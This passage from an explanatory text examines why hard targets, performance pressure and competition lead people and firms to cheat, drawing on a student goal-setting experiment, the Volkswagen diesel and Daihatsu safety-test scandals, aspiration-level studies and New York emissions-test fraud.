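| Goal with reward | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

Students with goals made more false claims than students without them, mostly when they had come close to the goal. Those who overstated some rounds and honestly reported missing the goal in others averaged 7.5 valid words in the overstated rounds and 5.0 in the honest ones. Some of the false claims were presumably miscounts, since students without a goal made them too. But careless students should also fail to claim some rounds in which they had made nine words. Overstatement was significantly more common than understatement in both groups with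 goals, while the two were about equal in the do-your-best group.

The money made less difference than the researchers had expected. The paid group overstated more than the unpaid group with the same goal, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that an unpaid goal has any effect is also weak. The gap between the unpaid group and the do-your-best group was significant under the researchers' one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, but would not be under the more usual two-sided test.

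These results fit poorly with the amoral calculator model. As far as the paid students could tell, they had no chance of being punished, so an amoral calculator would have claimed all seven rounds and kept the $14. Yet about 70 percent of the paid group never overstated, and those who did took only the money that went with their claims, except for one student who kept an extra dollar.

The stakes were tiny, and the students had no boss or career to worry about, so we can't infer from the percentages how many engineers or managers would cheat. The tendency to cheat after narrowly missing a target is more likely to carry over to the workplace.

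### The argument over "Goals Gone Wild"

The experiment ran counter to a large body of research. By 1990 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham had reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting, which generally found that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than with vague ones. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues accepted that goals improve performance but argued that managers set them too often and overlooked the side effects, including cheating. Such critics often cited the American retailer Sears, which in the early 1990s set difficult goals for the staff who advised customers on car repairs. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, California regulators found that Sears's repair shops had performed unnecessary repairs 90 percent of the time, and the company's chairman conceded that its goal setting had "created an environment where mistakes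 did occur".

Locke and Latham replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They objected that the critics relied on anecdotes and a few studies. Ordóñez and colleagues answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009).

Locke and Latham had a point about the anecdotes. Many firms set hard sales targets and are never investigated, so the Sears case can't show how often such targets lead to fraud. But their own hundreds of studies don't settle the question either, because most of them measured performance. When the experimenter counts the words a participant produces, the study can't show whether the participant would have lied about the total.

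The nearest thing to a replication is probably an experiment that Bram Cadsby, Fei Song and Francis Tapon published in 2010. It also used word puzzles, and participants misreported their results more often when pay depended on reaching a target than when they earned a fixed amount per word or competed for a prize. A later study, *Motivated to disengage*, criticizes earlier work, including the 2004 experiment, for assuming that people cheat to obtain the rewards of reaching a goal, and emphasizes their commitment to the goal instead. In the 2004 experiment, however, students who overstated their results had been no more committed to the goal beforehand than those who didn't.

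### Meeting earnings forecasts

Analysts and investors closely watch whether a listed company's profit meets their expectations. In *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Aneesh Raghunandan of the London School of Economics reports that firms seem to commit more wage theft, such as not paying overtime, and more workplace-safety violations when they risk missing an earnings target. He used a database of more than 350,000 penalties that American regulators had imposed since 2000.

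Firms that misled investors also committed more violations that save money quickly, but only in the same year. This timing suggests a response to pressure more than lasting dishonesty, which should have produced extra violations in the years before and after as well. Violations that pay off slowly came only after the false accounting had begun.

A related study by Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found a pattern similar to the one among students who narrowly missed their goals. Injury rates were higher at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Apparently, managers who are slightly short of a forecast can close the gap by raising workloads and cutting spending, which makes workers less safe.

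Neither study shows that anyone meant to break a rule. Raghunandan's link between wage theft and financial misconduct was, however, stronger outside the industries where wage violations are common, and in those other industries an underpaid worker is less likely to be the victim of mere sloppiness. (Whether struggling firms break more rules in general is the subject of the next section.)

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

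Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three U.S. felonies in March 2017 and agreed to a statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Prosecutors and company lawyers negotiated the statement, which omits some of what they knew and identifies managers only by letter, but it is still an unusually full account of how people in a large company decided to cheat.

The United States adopted new emission standards in 1998 and required full compliance from model year 2007. The standards sharply cut permitted emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, to an average of 0.07 grams per mile across a manufacturer's cars. To sell a model, a manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), based partly on tests in which the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The EPA refused to certify any car with a "defeat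 device", roughly defined as equipment that weakens the emission controls in normal driving without a permitted reason.

Selling diesel cars in America was an important strategic goal for Volkswagen, and a new 2-litre engine was central to the plan. Internal documents from as early as 2007 described "clean diesel" as a rival to Toyota's Prius hybrid, according to a New York State lawsuit reported by Fortune (2016). But by 2006, three managers in engine development had already realized that they could not design a diesel that both met the new emissions limit and attracted enough American customers. The engineer James Liang gave the same explanation in his guilty plea, reposted on the website Derechos, though American prosecutors were behind both accounts.

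New York's lawsuit alleged that the software was a cost-saving measure, because meeting the standards would have required overhauling the vehicles, according to a *New York Times* article archived by News Sniffer. The statement of facts contains no cost target but is more specific about performance, at least for a larger 3-litre engine that Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, developed for the same market. This engine cleaned its exhaust by injecting a solution of urea and water. Injecting enough on the road would have required more frequent servicing and a bigger tank, which meant a smaller boot. Audi's engineers wrote software that injected less when the car was not being tested.

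Volkswagen therefore lacked a lawful option only for a car with all the features it wanted. It could have sold a less convenient car, a more expensive one, or fewer cars. When researchers later tested three diesel cars on American roads, one, a BMW, mostly stayed within the emissions limit, though it was larger and more expensive than Volkswagen's mass-market models.

The idea for the 2-litre engine's software also came from Audi. In May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was purely for beating tests and could "absolutely not be used" as it stood for the American project. That autumn, lower-level engineers objected to the software and, with their supervisors' support, took the issue to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in about November 2006, this manager was told what the software was for, decided to go ahead, and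 told those present, in substance, not to get caught. A successor approved the project again after a contentious meeting in October 2007.

The software in Volkswagen's cars recognized the published test sequence and kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 35 times as much as the standards allowed. Volkswagen staff certified to regulators each model year that the cars complied, and the company advertised them as environmentally friendly.

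Some cars then began to break down. In 2012 engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road, which overstrained the exhaust system. They explained the problem to two senior managers, each of whom told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then refined the cheating software so that cars would start in road mode and switch only when they detected a test, partly by checking whether the steering wheel moved, since drivers don't steer when a car is tested on rollers. One of the two managers approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the new software during maintenance on cars already on the road and told owners that the update was an improvement.

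In March 2014 Volkswagen staff learned that researchers at West Virginia University had measured emissions of up to about 40 times the legal limit from two of its cars. Managers decided to appear cooperative while hiding the cause. For more than a year employees gave California's regulator false explanations and made useless repairs. A presentation to one manager in April 2014 described the substantial fines per vehicle that Volkswagen could face if it was caught. The threat of punishment now discouraged disclosure, because confessing would make punishment nearly certain and staying silent might avoid it. Regulators eventually threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that the cars controlled their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted using the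 defeat device two weeks later. Around the same time, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents.

The company had sold about 585,000 of the cars in the United States. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of about $11 billion for car owners and a fund to offset the pollution. Sentencing guidelines suggested a criminal fine of $17 billion to $34 billion. Prosecutors took about 20 percent off the bottom of that range for cooperation, then subtracted the $11 billion. RetailWire's *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Slammed With Prison Time Over $30 Billion Diesel Emissions Scandal* (2025) puts the total cost at more than $30 billion.

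Individuals waited much longer for their trials. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received a sentence of four and a half years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reported that a fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, opened in Braunschweig in November 2026. More than eleven years after the scandal broke, it remains unsettled who was responsible, as Brahmann (2026) writes in *VW-Dieselskandal*.

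### Daihatsu's safety tests

Volkswagen's engineers didn't have an engine that could do what their managers wanted. At Daihatsu, Toyota's wholly owned Japanese subsidiary that makes small cars, most of the cars could pass their safety tests, but the staff didn't have time to test them properly.

In April 2023, after someone alerted an outside body, Daihatsu admitted that it had rigged a side-collision test. Technicians had cut notches into the back of a plastic door lining so that it would not break into sharp edges. The company then appointed an independent committee of two lawyers and a vehicle-safety specialist, who interviewed 147 people and received survey answers from 3,642 employees. *Investigation Report (Summary Version)* (Kaiami, Nishina and Nakayama, 2023) presents the committee's findings.

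Investigators identified 174 further cases at Daihatsu. In 143 of these, staff had put false information in the test reports they sent to the authorities. In 28 they improperly altered or adjusted a vehicle or test equipment, and in three they manipulated the original data. The oldest case dated from 1989, and the number rose from 2014 onwards. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reported that 64 models and three engines were affected, including 22 models sold under Toyota's name.

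Many of the individual cases look almost trivial. When an airbag's control unit was not ready in time for a crash test, staff set off the airbag with a timer. They tested only the passenger's headrest and reported the result as the driver's. In one pedestrian-safety test, the impact was faster than the rules allowed, which made the test harder to pass. The car still passed, but a technician recorded a lower speed to avoid explaining the discrepancy to the examiners.

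The committee traced most of this to the way Daihatsu developed cars. The company saw fast development as its advantage over rivals and set schedules that assumed nothing would go wrong. Design work often overran, and since the launch date rarely moved, the delay left less time for certification, the last stage. Colleagues elsewhere in the company assumed that cars would pass. A crash test destroys the car, and Daihatsu built few test vehicles to save money, so the testers often had only one attempt.

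The committee found no evidence that senior managers had ordered the cheating or knowingly tolerated it, unlike at Volkswagen. With a few exceptions, nobody above group leader was involved. Managers knew little about certification work, and staff didn't expect help from them. Employees used the company's internal hotline 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023. A few messages touched on the causes of the test fraud, but none pointed to the fraud itself.

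After errors came to light in certification documents in 2019 and 2020, two departments warned Daihatsu's top management that development needed more time for test cars to match the cars it would sell. The company added two weeks. Kaiami and colleagues concluded that the executives deserved the blame before anyone else, and described the staff who cheated as ordinary employees driven into a corner.

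The committee counted only acts that staff did intentionally to pass, but it found that some staff did not clearly understand that their methods broke the rules, so not all of the 174 cases are equally deliberate. The cheating also did not usually hide a dangerous car. In a 2023 statement on Daihatsu's type-approval applications, Japan's transport ministry reported 142 cases involving vehicles for the Japanese market. Daihatsu's own checks found that 141 of them met the standards or had valid specifications. In the remaining case, the car might not have met the standard for doors unlocking after a side collision. The ministry still halted shipments of the models then in production until it had confirmed that they met the standards, and it later revoked approval for some of them.

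### Why hard targets do not usually lead to cheating

Most people with difficult targets miss them honestly. More than two-thirds of the paid students did so even though lying appeared to carry no risk, and engineers often miss deadlines. Something besides strain must therefore have contributed to the violations at Volkswagen and Daihatsu.

Employees can cheat without orders from above, as Daihatsu's testers did. They can also cheat without believing that it is harmless. Daihatsu's staff often did believe that, and were mostly right about their cars, but Volkswagen's managers knew that their cars exceeded the limit.

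In both companies, however, the people with the problem could fake the result in a way the regulator was unlikely to notice. Volkswagen's engineers knew the test sequence in advance and could borrow working software from Audi. At Daihatsu, the department that ran the crash tests also wrote up the results and prepared the reports for the authorities, and nobody checked those reports against the original data. The committee thought the testers would not have cheated if there had been proper checks. Schweitzer and colleagues likewise suggest that goals may not cause much extra cheating when other people can see the results.

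Both companies also kept their targets after people had explained why they were hard to meet. At Volkswagen, engineers took their objections to a manager who could have delayed or dropped the project, but the manager told them to continue. At Daihatsu, leaders heard that the schedule was too short but barely changed it. After seeing a warning have so little effect, staff will probably not give another.

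Cheating at two companies doesn't prove that rigid targets and weak checks are enough to cause violations, because staff at many other companies may have obeyed the rules under the same conditions. Daihatsu's history offers a limited comparison, since cases multiplied as the company pushed for faster development. But the opportunity to cheat grew at the same time as the pressure. From 2013, just before the increase began, the safety department handled both testing and reporting for many crash tests, and Toyota gave Daihatsu more models to develop. The committee's figures can't separate the two effects. To address both, it recommended that Daihatsu allow more time for development and take certification away from the people who developed the cars.

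## Whether failing or successful firms break more rules

Volkswagen was growing and highly profitable in the years before its diesel fraud came to light. Strain theory, which traces violations to goals that people can't reach lawfully, seems to predict that struggling firms will break the most rules, and early evidence supported this. *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance* (Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues, 2019) cites studies from 1979 onwards that link poor financial results to lawbreaking, environmental violations and accidents. Other researchers have since found more violations among firms that were doing unusually well. Both findings could be right if managers respond to the gap between the firm's results and the results they expect.

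### Aspiration levels

A firm's aspiration level is the performance it treats as satisfactory. The idea comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). On their account, managers mostly keep to their routines while results are satisfactory, and start looking for something to change when results fall short. That search may lead them to buy a new machine, adopt a new strategy or break a rule.

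Managers can judge results against the firm's own past or against its rivals. Researchers often measure results by return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of what the firm owns. If R is this year's return, and R₁ and R₂ are the returns of the two years before, Wiengarten and colleagues calculate

distance from the firm's own past = R − (R₁ + R₂) / 2

distance from its industry = R − the industry's average return this year.

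Suppose a firm earned 14 and 12 percent in the past two years and earns 10 percent now, while its industry averages 6 percent. Its managers may feel that they are failing because it is three points below its own average for the past two years, even though it is four points above its industry. More than a third of the firms in the British sample described below were in a similarly mixed position, above one level and below the other.

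Firms that fall short of a target are tempted to break rules partly because a violation can help quickly. A factory manager can cut safety spending this month, whereas new equipment takes time and money. People also take more risks when they face a loss than when they stand to gain, according to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Suppose a manager expects to miss a target by $10 million, and a violation has an 80 percent chance of closing the gap and a 20 percent chance of costing the firm $60 million. The expected loss from the violation is $12 million, so an amoral calculator would accept the miss, but a manager who hates the certain loss might gamble anyway.

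By the same theory, managers of a firm above its aspiration level should avoid risk. Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, used loss aversion and hubris to explain why they might not. Loss aversion matters because a firm and its investors soon treat a very good year as normal, but results can't keep improving at the same rate forever. Managers who see the decline coming face a loss even though the firm is still doing well. Mishina said in *When good companies do bad things* (2009), a Michigan State University press release, that they can cut corners and perhaps get caught, or miss the goals and be "punished for sure".

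Hubris, or overconfidence, leads managers who have repeatedly succeeded to underestimate p, the probability of punishment in Becker's condition. The researchers also describe a "house money" effect in *Sustaining Success* (2016), a summary of their work. Unexpected profits feel like a gambler's winnings, which are easier to risk than the gambler's own money.

Wiengarten and colleagues use Volkswagen to illustrate loss aversion. Although profitable, the company was falling short of its goal of becoming the world's largest carmaker, and it needed American diesel sales to get there. They illustrate hubris with the oil company BP, which had a highly profitable decade and several fatal accidents before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Although these explanations are easy to fit to a scandal afterwards, they are much harder to tell apart in data on many firms.

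### Violations by successful firms

Mishina and colleagues studied 194 large American manufacturers in the S&P 500 share index from 1990 to 1999. *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, in strategy+business, reports that they found almost 500 incidents, including environmental violations, anticompetitive actions, false claims and fraud, by searching newspapers, Securities and Exchange Commission documents, and specialist sources such as the newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter. They used return on assets to judge a company's performance against its own aspirations, and share price to judge it against investors' expectations. They counted a company as prominent if it appeared on *Fortune*'s list of the most admired companies.

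The further a company rose above its own aspirations or investors' expectations, the more likely it was to break the law. The link with investors' expectations was stronger at prominent, admired companies, where an exceptionally high share price was associated with more violations than at less well-known ones. When results were disappointing, however, prominence seemed to deter violations.

Newspapers write more about admired companies, so a search of newspapers will find more of their offences. If that were the whole explanation, prominent companies should have had more recorded violations in bad years too. But press attention may also rise with the share price, and successful years would then produce more recorded violations even if the companies' behaviour never changed.

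The violations might also cause the success. Price-fixing raises profits, and false accounts can raise a share price, so some companies may have exceeded expectations because they were already breaking the law. Similarly, Raghunandan (2021) found in *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* that wage theft is more common at firms that just meet or beat their earnings targets, but underpaying workers may have helped those firms reach their targets.

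Mishina and colleagues could not tell whether loss aversion or hubris was the cause. Wiengarten and colleagues tried to separate the two by studying private British manufacturers, which have no public share price to defend. They took 187 firms that courts had convicted of breaching environmental or safety rules between 2008 and 2012, and matched each with a firm of similar sales in the same industry that had no breach that year. Of the convicted firms, 157 had broken safety rules.

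Conviction is a strict measure of wrongdoing. In 2017/18, employers reported 70,062 accidents to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator. The regulator issued 11,522 enforcement notices, and its prosecutions led to only 493 convictions. It prosecutes in extreme cases, for example when a violation has killed someone or a firm has repeatedly ignored the rules. Whether a firm is convicted therefore depends partly on whether its violations happen to injure someone.

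In Wiengarten and colleagues' statistical model, a firm was more likely to be convicted the further its return on assets was above or below its aspiration level. The likelihood rose significantly more steeply for firms above their industry's average than for firms above their own past performance. But the simple counts were almost the same for the two groups.

| Return on assets in the previous year | Convicted firms | Matched firms |
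|---|---|---|
| Above both own past and industry | 65 | 65 |
| Above industry, below own past | 38 | 41 |
| Above own past, below industry | 29 | 33 |
| Below both | 55 | 48 |

Counts ignore how far a firm was above or below its aspiration level, but the correlations between those distances and conviction were also close to zero. The largest, for firms below their own past performance, had a magnitude of 0.09. The pattern appears only after the model adjusts for factors such as firm size, wages and administrative spending. One adjustment corrects for hidden differences between firms, and the researchers calculated it partly from return on assets, the same figure that defines the aspiration measures. The result is fragile because it depends on these adjustments, although they may be justified, since large firms were more likely to be convicted and this could have hidden a real pattern.

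The researchers used slack, meaning spare machinery, labour or stock, to choose between the two explanations. A loss-averse manager should use up the slack before risking a violation, while an overconfident one sees no need to look for alternatives. For firms above their aspiration levels, slack did not reduce the likelihood of a conviction in five of six tests, and the researchers concluded that hubris was the better explanation. They acknowledged that this evidence is indirect, as nobody measured the managers' confidence. With only 374 firms, a test can also easily miss a real effect. The results for firms below their aspiration levels were odd too, because spare stock went with fewer convictions but spare capacity went with more.

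Public accounts of the work were less cautious. In an Australian National University press release, *Hubris behind corporate unethical behavior, research finds* (2019), lead researcher Di Fan said overconfidence led company directors to think they would escape detection or that success justified breaking the rules. Fan also said fines would have to be five or six times higher to deter firms. The matched comparison can't support that figure because it treats all convictions alike, regardless of the fine.

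### Violations by firms that fall short

A larger and more recent American sample supports the prediction that underperforming firms break more rules. In *When Do Firms Crack Under Pressure?*, Gonsalves (2023) followed companies in the S&P 1500, a broader share index, from 2000 to 2017. Companies whose performance fell short were at greater risk of misconduct, which Gonsalves measured by the material legal claims (those significant enough to matter to investors) filed against them.

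Claims are accusations, so poor performance may raise their number in this study even if firms behave no differently. Shareholders who have just lost money have more reason to sue, for example, as do employees who have just lost their jobs. In the same way, fame may raise the number of newspaper reports in the study by Mishina and colleagues.

Gonsalves also found that the risk was higher in underperforming companies where lawyers had influence over decisions. Gonsalves argues that lawyers under pressure push the boundaries of the law, which fits the cases where a firm knowingly relies on a convenient reading of the rule. The causation could also run the other way, since a company that expects legal trouble has good reason to give its lawyers more say.

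Underperforming companies were less likely to resort to misconduct when others in their industry had been caught. Gonsalves calls the offenders "negative role models". The finding supports the idea that managers learn the risk of punishment from what happens to firms like theirs. But it concerns rivals who were caught, and managers may draw a very different lesson from rivals who cheat and prosper. Firms might also learn from a scandal to hide their violations better, which would reduce the number of claims too.

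The type of violation may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. *Under Pressure* (Gonsalves, 2019), an earlier version of the research, separated economic and labour offences, which managers can decide on at short notice, from environmental and product offences, which tend to result from carelessness or complexity. Underperforming companies were most likely to commit the offences under managers' direct control. If this distinction holds, the British convictions, all for safety and environmental breaches, may include many for breaches that nobody chose to commit. A successful factory running at full speed could have more accidents even if its managers were not arrogant.

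Xu, Zhou and Du (2019), in *Deviant Versus Aspirational Risk Taking*, also argue that weak and strong performers take different kinds of risk. They claim that poor performers focus on short-term solutions to immediate problems and so are more likely to turn to deviant ones such as bribery.

*Status and Corporate Illegality* (Krishnan and Kozhikode, 2015) examined Indian banks' use of illegal methods to recover loans between 2005 and 2009. High-status banks were particularly likely to use these methods, especially when the quality of their loans had declined or fallen behind that of their peers. Regulators and investors judge loan quality largely by the share of loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, so forcing borrowers to pay improves the figure. Krishnan and Kozhikode argue that a high-status bank has more to lose when its partners discover that it is no better than others. Banks used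 illegal methods less when their business partners cared more about social responsibility.

Judging by reputation, an outsider would have counted many of the offending banks as successful, but their managers saw a shortfall. This difference is probably the best way to reconcile strain theory with the findings on successful firms. However, the evidence comes from one industry in one country, and loan recovery is an unusually direct remedy for a bank's problem.

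### Pressure as employees describe it

Employees' own descriptions capture pressure more directly than financial results, which show only that a firm has missed or beaten some level and leave researchers to guess how much that matters to the people who work there. *Three essays on Organizational Culture* (Cavicchini, 2022) includes a study, conducted with Fabrizio Ferraro and Sampsa Samila, of employee reviews of 925 listed American companies on the website Glassdoor from 2008 to 2019. The researchers used a computer program to sort the words in the reviews' lists of complaints into topics. One topic included "goal", "number", "push" and "pressure", and they used its share of a company's reviews to measure performance pressure. The average share was 3.1 percent, and finance and retail companies had the highest shares.

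They compared this measure with the penalties each company incurred the following year, as recorded in Violation Tracker, a database of American enforcement cases. A one-point increase in the share was associated with about $730,000 more in penalties, compared with an average of roughly $3 million a year. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). *Under Pressure*, an earlier version by Cavicchini, Ferraro and Samila with 880 companies, reported that high-pressure companies were 68 percent more likely to be fined. The later version measures the amount paid and does not repeat that figure.

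Neither profitability nor sales growth had a detectable link with the next year's penalties in this analysis. That would make sense if pressure matters more than success or failure. However, the model tested only whether penalties rose or fell steadily with performance, so it would have missed an increase in violations among both the weakest and strongest performers.

The researchers expected formal procedures to weaken the effect of pressure, because written rules make work easier to check. They expected decentralization to strengthen it, because local managers have more freedom. Both results were in the predicted direction, but neither reached the usual standard of significance (p was about 0.09 for formal procedures and 0.08 for decentralization). When the researchers split the sample, pressure had a significant effect in decentralized companies but not in the others. This split doesn't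 establish that the two groups differ, because the direct test of that difference is the one with a p-value of about 0.08.

The measure of formal procedures is also doubtful. The program looked for complaints containing words similar to "bureaucratic" and "red tape", so it recorded how much employees disliked their company's procedures. A company with strict, well-designed checks that nobody minds would score low.

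A more serious problem is that penalties often come years after the violation. Volkswagen, for example, pleaded guilty more than ten years after its managers approved the cheating software. Pressure that employees report one year before a penalty may therefore have begun after the offence, perhaps because an investigation had already hurt the business.

Reader and Gillespie, in *Target pressure and corporate scandals*, found a similar association in 71,830 employee reviews of 218 companies. Companies whose employees wrote more about pressure to meet unrealistic targets were at greater risk of a scandal. Employees described targets beyond their control, serious consequences for missing them, and a belief that the ends justified the means. The agreement between the two studies lends the finding some support, but both used reviews that people chose to write, and unhappy employees may be more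 inclined to write them.

### Detected violations and actual ones

All these researchers counted violations, accusations or scandals that somebody had brought to light. What they observed was

recorded violations = actual violations × share detected,

and the share detected probably differs between successful and failing firms. Imagine 1,000 prominent firms, of which 100 break a rule, and 1,000 obscure, struggling firms, of which 150 do. If 40 percent of the violations at prominent firms come to light and 20 percent of those at struggling firms, the records will show 40 offenders among the prominent firms and 30 among the others. A researcher would conclude that prominent firms offend more, when in fact they offend less.

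Comparing a company with itself in other years, as Cavicchini did, removes constant differences in scrutiny, but not changes in scrutiny that accompany changes in performance, as when a company becomes famous or its shareholders start looking for someone to blame. Matching firms can also leave differences in scrutiny. Wiengarten and colleagues matched firms on sales and industry but still found more convictions among those with more employees, and acknowledged that inspectors might simply visit those firms more often.

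Wiengarten and colleagues state that they cannot tell from their data whether a breach was intentional, so pressure may simply have made people careless.

Random inspections would allow a fairer comparison, because a firm's fame or recent results would not affect its chance of being inspected. Britain's safety inspectors carry out some random inspections, but the convictions in the matched study also include cases that began with a serious accident.

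## Competitive pressure from rivals who break the rules

Gonsalves found that underperforming companies behaved better after a scandal at another firm in their industry. But rivals who break a rule and get away with it pressure a firm to break it too, because they may be able to charge less or launch sooner than a firm that obeys.

### How competition spreads a violation

The economist Andrei Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition spreads. Customs bribery is one of his examples. An importer that bribes an official instead of paying the higher tariff can bring in goods at a lower cost than its honest rivals. If it passes some of the saving on to customers, those rivals have to match its prices while paying the full tariff. Where competition has already removed any spare profit, they must start bribing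 too or close.

The argument holds only if breaking the rule saves money or time, or makes the product more attractive. Customers or investors must also reward the firm for this, either because they can't see the violation or because they don't mind it. Enforcement must be patchy enough that the expected penalty doesn't cancel the advantage. Under these conditions, a compliant firm loses sales or funding until it copies its rivals or leaves the market. The violation can become more common even if no manager changes their mind about it, because compliant firms leave the market.

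Few real markets are so harsh, and Shleifer offers a milder version of the argument for the rest. Suppose a firm's owner dislikes breaking rules and will give up some profit to avoid it. Ethical conduct is then a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer. When rivals cut their costs by breaking a rule, prices fall, which lowers the owner's income and makes the owner less willing to give up profit to follow the rules. On this account, firms with money to spare should comply more. The underperforming companies in Gonsalves's study fit that prediction, but the admired manufacturers that Mishina and colleagues studied do not.

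Investors can apply the same pressure. During the technology bubble, companies that reported higher earnings could raise money more cheaply. Many young technology firms funded their operations by issuing shares, and Shleifer suggests that some might not have survived without creative accounting. Established firms with low share prices risked takeover by companies with overvalued shares.

Shleifer doubted that markets would correct this on their own. Shoppers may eventually turn against child labour, but a subcontractor that refuses to hire children today could go bankrupt before they do. Appeals to conscience work better on a firm like Nike, whose brand earns it more than it needs to stay in business. Governments can ban a practice, but Shleifer expected bans to fail where governments had limited power to enforce them. He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies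 richer, and richer societies will pay for both ethical conduct and enforcement. His paper relies on examples and does not measure whether firms in more competitive industries break more rules.

### A game between two firms

A simple game shows how a rival's behaviour changes how much a firm gains by breaking a rule. Two identical firms each decide whether to obey the rule, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one firm's profit in millions of dollars, using invented numbers.

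| This firm's choice | Rival obeys | Rival breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 10 | 3 |
| Break the rule, no penalty | 12 | 7 |
| Break the rule, expected penalty of 3 | 9 | 4 |

With no penalty, a firm whose rival obeys the rule earns 12 by breaking it and 10 by obeying. If the rival breaks the rule, the firm earns 7 by breaking it too and 3 by obeying. Each firm therefore earns more by breaking the rule whatever the other does, and both end up with 7 instead of the 10 they would earn if both obeyed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to obey don't help, because each firm would still earn more by breaking its promise.

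Liver-transplant centres in the United States seem to have ended up in a similar position. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier study by co-author Jason Snyder, which found that competing centres put patients in intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. This was dishonest, though within the centres' legal discretion. Because rival centres did the same, the outcome was about the same as if all of them had been honest.

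Now suppose the government imposes an expected penalty of $3 million. Against a rival that obeys, breaking the rule now earns $9 million, less than the $10 million from obeying. Against a rival that breaks the rule, breaking it too earns $4 million, while obeying earns $3 million. Each firm would obey if it were sure the other would, but neither wants to be the only one to obey. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, in which either both firms obey or both break the rule.

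The gain G in Becker's condition is therefore not a fixed number. In this example it is $2 million when the rival obeys and $4 million when the rival doesn't. An expected penalty below $2 million deters neither firm, and one above $4 million deters both. In between, the result depends on what each firm believes about the other. If q is the probability that the rival obeys, then with an expected penalty of $3 million

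profit from obeying = 10q + 3(1 − q)

profit from breaking the rule = 9q + 4(1 − q),

and obeying pays more when q is above one half.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the government has to change the payoffs by raising the fine or the chance of punishment, and telling a firm that its rival obeys the rules doesn't help. In an assurance game, good evidence that the rival is obeying can be enough to make a firm obey too. This evidence could come from an inspectorate that publishes its results or an auditor that both firms trust. A larger fine would also work, if the firms could pay it.

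Outsiders can't easily tell which game a group of firms is playing, because in both games every firm may break the rule and blame the others. AI developers that trained their models on pirated books, discussed in a later section, could have been in either position. Managers in a prisoner's dilemma also have a reason to say they would comply if everyone else did, since that sounds better than admitting they would break the rule anyway. A firm's behavior when it knows its rivals are complying is better evidence than what its managers say.

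### Vehicle emission tests in New York

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state also fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when Bennett and colleagues studied the market. Garages therefore couldn't compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers were 11 percent less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car, and a garage that lost a customer could also lose repair work worth thousands of dollars a year.

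The researchers examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The average facility had 1.6. They compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. The adjustment was needed because newer cars are more likely to pass an honest test, so garages that test more of them will have higher pass rates.

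Each additional competitor was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, that amounts to passing a little more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor probably had about three times this average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no facility had had a competitor that close.

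Higher pass rates could have a legitimate cause, so the researchers looked for cases where competition should make little or no difference. Police departments, utilities and similar organizations ran 442 facilities that tested only their own vehicles and therefore had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these facilities did not rise with the number of facilities nearby. Competition also had no detectable effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

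Further evidence comes from a known method of fraud. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but the computer's self-checks are then incomplete until the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed cars from model year 2000 or earlier to take the test with two self-checks incomplete, but newer cars with only one, so the trick was much easier with older cars. Each additional competitor was associated with a pass rate about 0.25 percentage points higher among the older cars, and with almost no difference among the newer ones.

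New facilities, about three-quarters of which closed within two years, responded more strongly to competition. Each competitor was associated with an increase in pass rates that was 0.22 percentage points larger at new facilities than at established ones. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead a "race to the bottom", but their own figures make this doubtful for most places. With no competitor nearby, a new facility's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established one's, so it would have needed about five competitors to become more lenient.

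Fraud is the most likely explanation for the overall pattern, although the researchers didn't identify any particular test as fraudulent. They also acknowledge that they can't establish causation, since garages choose where to open. Earlier studies they cite from California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed an older, more easily faked test. If cheating was anywhere near that common under the newer test, local competition accounts for only a small part of it.

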